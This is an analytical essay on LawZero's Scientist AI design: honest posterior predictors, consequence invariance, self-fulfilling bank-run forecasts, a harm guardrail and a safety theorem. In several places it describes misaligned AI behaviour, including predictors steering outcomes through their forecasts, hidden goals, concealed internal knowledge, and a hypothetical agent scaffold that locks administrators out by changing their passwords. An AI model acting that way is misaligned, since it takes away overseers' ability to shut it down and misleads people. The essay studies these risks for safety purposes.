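where Dₙ is the fixed collection of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities the system starts with before it sees any data. Pₙ is the posterior, the result of revising the prior by Bayes' rule. The prior covers causal models, which describe what causes what, and favours those with shorter descriptions.

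The training loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the predictor can't reduce its loss by changing the world. By contrast, a theatre's forecaster scored on its published forecasts could improve its score by making donors more generous. If two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages their predictions and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them.

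Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, but its answers can still be wrong because there may be too little data, the prior may be poor, and no real network can calculate the posterior exactly. To approximate the posterior more closely, the system can evaluate several explanations from the Explainer and average the results, much as a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a theorem. LawZero plans to start the predictor from random settings because an existing language model might already have picked up human drives.

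Scientist AI favours short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does, so Mark Xu's worry about hostile beings inside a predictor's hypotheses applies to it too. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can describe hostile agents without being one. If such agents were the best explanation of the data, they argue, the system's explanations would reveal them and its estimates of harm would rise. This is a good answer when the hypothesis predicts the harm. In Xu's version, though, the beings choose what their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict no harm.

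### Consequence invariance

Even with an honest target, training could favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have. The design therefore requires consequence invariance, which means that no update to the predictor depends on what its answers cause in the world. This rule doesn't restrict which subjects the system can learn about.

| What the developer does | Does the rule allow it? |
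|---|---|
| Corrects an answer towards what the fixed data support | Yes |
| Trains the predictor to say what would happen if it announced a 99% chance of a bank failure | Yes |
| Rewards answers that people rate highly | No |
| Reinforces published forecasts that score well | No |
| Compares several versions after release and keeps the most accurate | No |
| Adds events that followed a release to the data for a later version | Yes, as ordinary records |

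The rule against comparing versions after release prevents the process by which population-based training made honest forecasters steer outcomes. Companies would find the rule hard to follow, because people normally choose a forecaster by its record. A company that kept the version with the most accurate published forecasts would break the rule even if it never changed the training code.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Imagine relabelling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

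Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, it gives the same answer when two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior are swapped. The true posterior always has this property, but a partly trained predictor usually doesn't. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor the same way as a copy of it with the two futures' labels swapped.

In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A system could steer the counter toward +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a step right whenever the counter is left of +5 and 25% whenever it is right of it. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because if it forecasts a 75% chance of a step right at +3, it must forecast a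 75% chance of a step left at −3, which pushes the counter away from +5.

The predictor could still pull the counter towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. A bank's failure is also not the mirror image of its survival, since failure has effects that survival lacks. The formal property therefore probably offers little protection against a forecast that starts a bank run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They also say that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule about training is an open question.

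### Which forecast the bank gets

The three papers differ on how to treat forecasts that affect their own outcomes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect. This resembles the counterfactual oracle and has the same weakness. In a nervous month, the bank with three correct forecasts has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes anything. The system would announce 20%, depositors would react, and the true chance would rise to 26%.

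The 2026 versions take the reaction into account. The system is asked for the probability of failure if it were to publish 2%, then if it were to publish 16%, and so on. A scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(the bank fails | do(publish q)).

The "do" marks an intervention, so the predictor treats the number as if somebody had set it from outside. The number can then change the predictor's forecast of what depositors will do next, but not its estimate of the state of the bank's books. Without the "do", the predictor might infer that the books were terrible, because a well-informed system would publish 99% only if they were.

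For the bank, forecasts of 2%, about 16% and 99% all pass this test. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among such answers without considering their consequences, for example by taking the one that "commits the least about the future". If this means the forecast closest to even odds, the system publishes the forecast of about 16%.

| Version | Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails |
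|---|---|---|
| February 2025: predict as if the system had no effect | 20% | 26% |
| March 2026: take the correct forecast that commits the least | 16% | 16% |
| July 2026: the scaffold may take the safest correct forecast | 2% | 2% |

A rule that ignores consequences when choosing a forecast stops the system from using that choice to pursue a goal, but the choice can still be dangerous. Here the rule makes the bank almost eight times as likely to fail as the calm forecast would. Picking one of the three numbers at random would be worse, with an average chance of failure of 39%. If the correct forecasts for a war next year were 1% and 40%, the same rule would publish 40%.

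In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues no longer keep the scaffold blind to the effects of its forecasts. When more than one forecast would be correct, the scaffold may prefer the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm, as long as it follows explicit rules that people can audit. This prevents the bank failure, but the system as a whole now picks forecasts for their effects, using values that its designers supply. Few people would object to preventing bank failures, but elections are harder. If 30% and 70% would both be correct forecasts for a candidate, choosing either would favor one side.

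If no forecast is correct, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the example of the sudden rescue loan, that forecast is just above 30%, which is 25 points too high because publishing it triggers the loan.

All of this depends on knowing how people would react to numbers that nobody publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding what happens to the data. They also assume that the causes at work in the future were already at work in the past. Records of old bank runs may well show how frightened depositors behave, but they can't show how far depositors will trust a forecaster that has never published anything.

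### The guardrail

Before an answer goes out, the guardrail estimates how much it would raise the risk of a harmful event H that the designers have specified. It measures risk in log-odds: for a probability p, this is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The guardrail withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if q is published − log-odds of H if nothing is published ≥ α,

where α is a limit set in advance. The predictor supplies both probabilities, so the guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates of harm.

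Suppose H is the bank's failure and α is 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds. In the nervous month, publishing 99% would multiply the odds of failure by about 400, so the guardrail blocks it. The 20% forecast of the 2025 version passes because it multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and the 16% forecast passes because it makes failure slightly less likely than silence does. The guardrail compares each answer with silence rather than with the best available answer, so the rule for choosing among correct forecasts still matters.

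Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, but say that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. A bank whose forecast suddenly disappears could be such a case.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Ten answers that each multiply the odds of a disaster by 1.5 would all pass the guardrail, but together they could raise its chance from 1% to 37%. The safety argument must therefore also assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind this guardrail would stay within an overall limit on risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving each deployment a fixed risk budget to spread over its answers, but they leave the details to later work.

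### The safety theorem

The theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with permanent silence. The theorem states that at every step t of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

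The proof is short:

1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training loss.
2. Find the share of dangerous predictors in each band when the settings are random. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
3. Assume that training never multiplies the share in any band by more than C_bad.
4. The share in every band is then at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

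If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the theorem would give no protection. The bound depends on the starting share and the multiplier, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

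They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 messages to each user, or about 10,000 messages in total, all in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

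Errors in a trained network are rarely independent, and the theorem doesn't require them to be. If one predictor in a hundred had the misconception that slow psychological harm never happens, it would misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors would be 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by requiring a minimum share of training questions about harm, so that training would penalise such a misconception. They accept that dangerous predictors would be more common if the relevant errors barely affected the loss.

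The other number, C_bad, should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours harm. A dangerous predictor could still share some feature with accurate ones by coincidence, and training would then favour both. The old dispute about whether the best predictors are goal-seekers matters most here. If accurate prediction usually came from an inner search that pursued goals, dangerous predictors could be common among accurate networks, even though they are rare among random ones. Researchers can't settle the dispute by sampling random networks, because almost none of them predict well.

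Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about training. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. The result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or whether a partly trained predictor is safe to use.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement that accompanied the paper, stresses that the argument covers only the risk of hidden goals in the predictor itself. The bank could fail in several ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

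| Excluded from the theorem | How it could ruin the bank |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | The data include few bank runs, so the system underestimates how depositors will react |
| Misuse | A speculator asks which rumour would be most likely to start a run, and spreads it |
| Agents built on the predictor | A trading program asks which trades would earn the most and makes them, including some that cause a run |
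| Several predictors at once | Two systems react to each other's forecasts, and both forecasts keep rising |
| A rigged prior or data | Somebody chooses records that make a dangerous forecast look harmless |

Excluding honest mistakes leaves a serious gap when forecasts can affect what they predict. The argument that harm is rare is strongest when harm requires thousands of coordinated errors, but one bad forecast and one misjudgment by the guardrail may be enough to cause a bank run.

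The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no evidence that some kind of answer is harmful, that kind of answer will count as safe under the posterior, and a predictor that gives it won't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

LawZero concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible for hidden goals, because a predictor that lied to pursue one would have to give less accurate answers. It doesn't hold for misuse, since the speculator benefits from an accurate answer too. To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only questions about facts and refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Read strictly,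 the second rule would exclude questions about bank runs, elections and share prices, which all depend on what people do.

### Could the system hide what it knows?

In AI safety, "eliciting latent knowledge" means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. A predictor might calculate that a water plan will ruin farms' wells but answer that it won't. In Scientist AI, the Explainer has to state the reasons for an answer in ordinary language, and the predictor gives each reason a probability. Those probabilities determine the final answer, so the explanation can't be invented afterwards. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent and the loss goes up.

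Bengio and colleagues describe this as a partial solution. It covers only what the system can put into words, and a network may also rely on internal patterns that no sentence expresses. For those patterns, they rely on the theorem, arguing that hidden reasoning becomes dangerous only if it produces a long series of coordinated wrong answers, which they expect to be rare.

Fornasiere and colleagues would allow the component that generates explanations to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them. But a generator that produced thousands of arguments could find the few that exploit the estimator's mistakes, just as a search through thousands of water plans finds the cheap ones whose harm nobody noticed.

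### From predictor to agent again

In April 2026, Bengio discussed the design on a podcast with Robert Wiblin, who said the biggest practical objection to it is that people want agents. Bengio agreed that they do. In the short term, he wants to use the predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents. He then wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

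This is almost the same loop that Jaan Tallinn warned about in 2011, with a safety goal added. The safety goal helps if the designers have thought of the right harms. In the earlier example of a scaffold that keeps a website running, the most effective action was to change the administrators' passwords. Bengio and colleagues include the loss of people's ability to shut the system down in their list of harmful events. If H is that event, the guardrail would block the password change, and the scaffold would rent a spare server instead. If H covered only financial losses, the scaffold would change the passwords.

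Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They don't think the predictor needs one, because its goals don't depend on how harm is defined. But an agent, like the town's adviser, would tend to find options whose harm the definition omits or the predictor underestimates. Bengio told Wiblin that he could extend the mathematical guarantees to agents, but the July paper leaves agents to future work.

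Consequence invariance also wouldn't stop another company from building such a loop around the pure predictor, because the selection happens after training.

Wiblin reports that critics doubt how technically sound the approach would be in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. He was also sceptical of Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because if it were, the leading companies would have reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps these companies focused on small improvements. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

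### What researchers still have to test

Neither of the 2026 papers reports an experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. The main untested points are whether software can reliably separate claims from facts, whether the predictor interprets factual questions as intended, how closely a real network can approach the posterior, whether it can estimate the effects of forecasts that nobody publishes, and whether dangerous predictors are as rare as the theorem requires.

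Some of these are fairly easy to check. Researchers could ask a trained predictor about the same subject both as a fact and as somebody's claim, then reword or translate the question to see whether the answers stay consistent. Bengio and colleagues suggest such tests and add that an experiment could start from an existing language model. This would be much cheaper than training from scratch, but the result wouldn't meet their requirements.

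The rarity of dangerous predictors is much harder to test. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search of 1,000 predictors could find none even if about 1 in 300 were dangerous. The theorem needs a share small enough to remain tiny after training has multiplied it.
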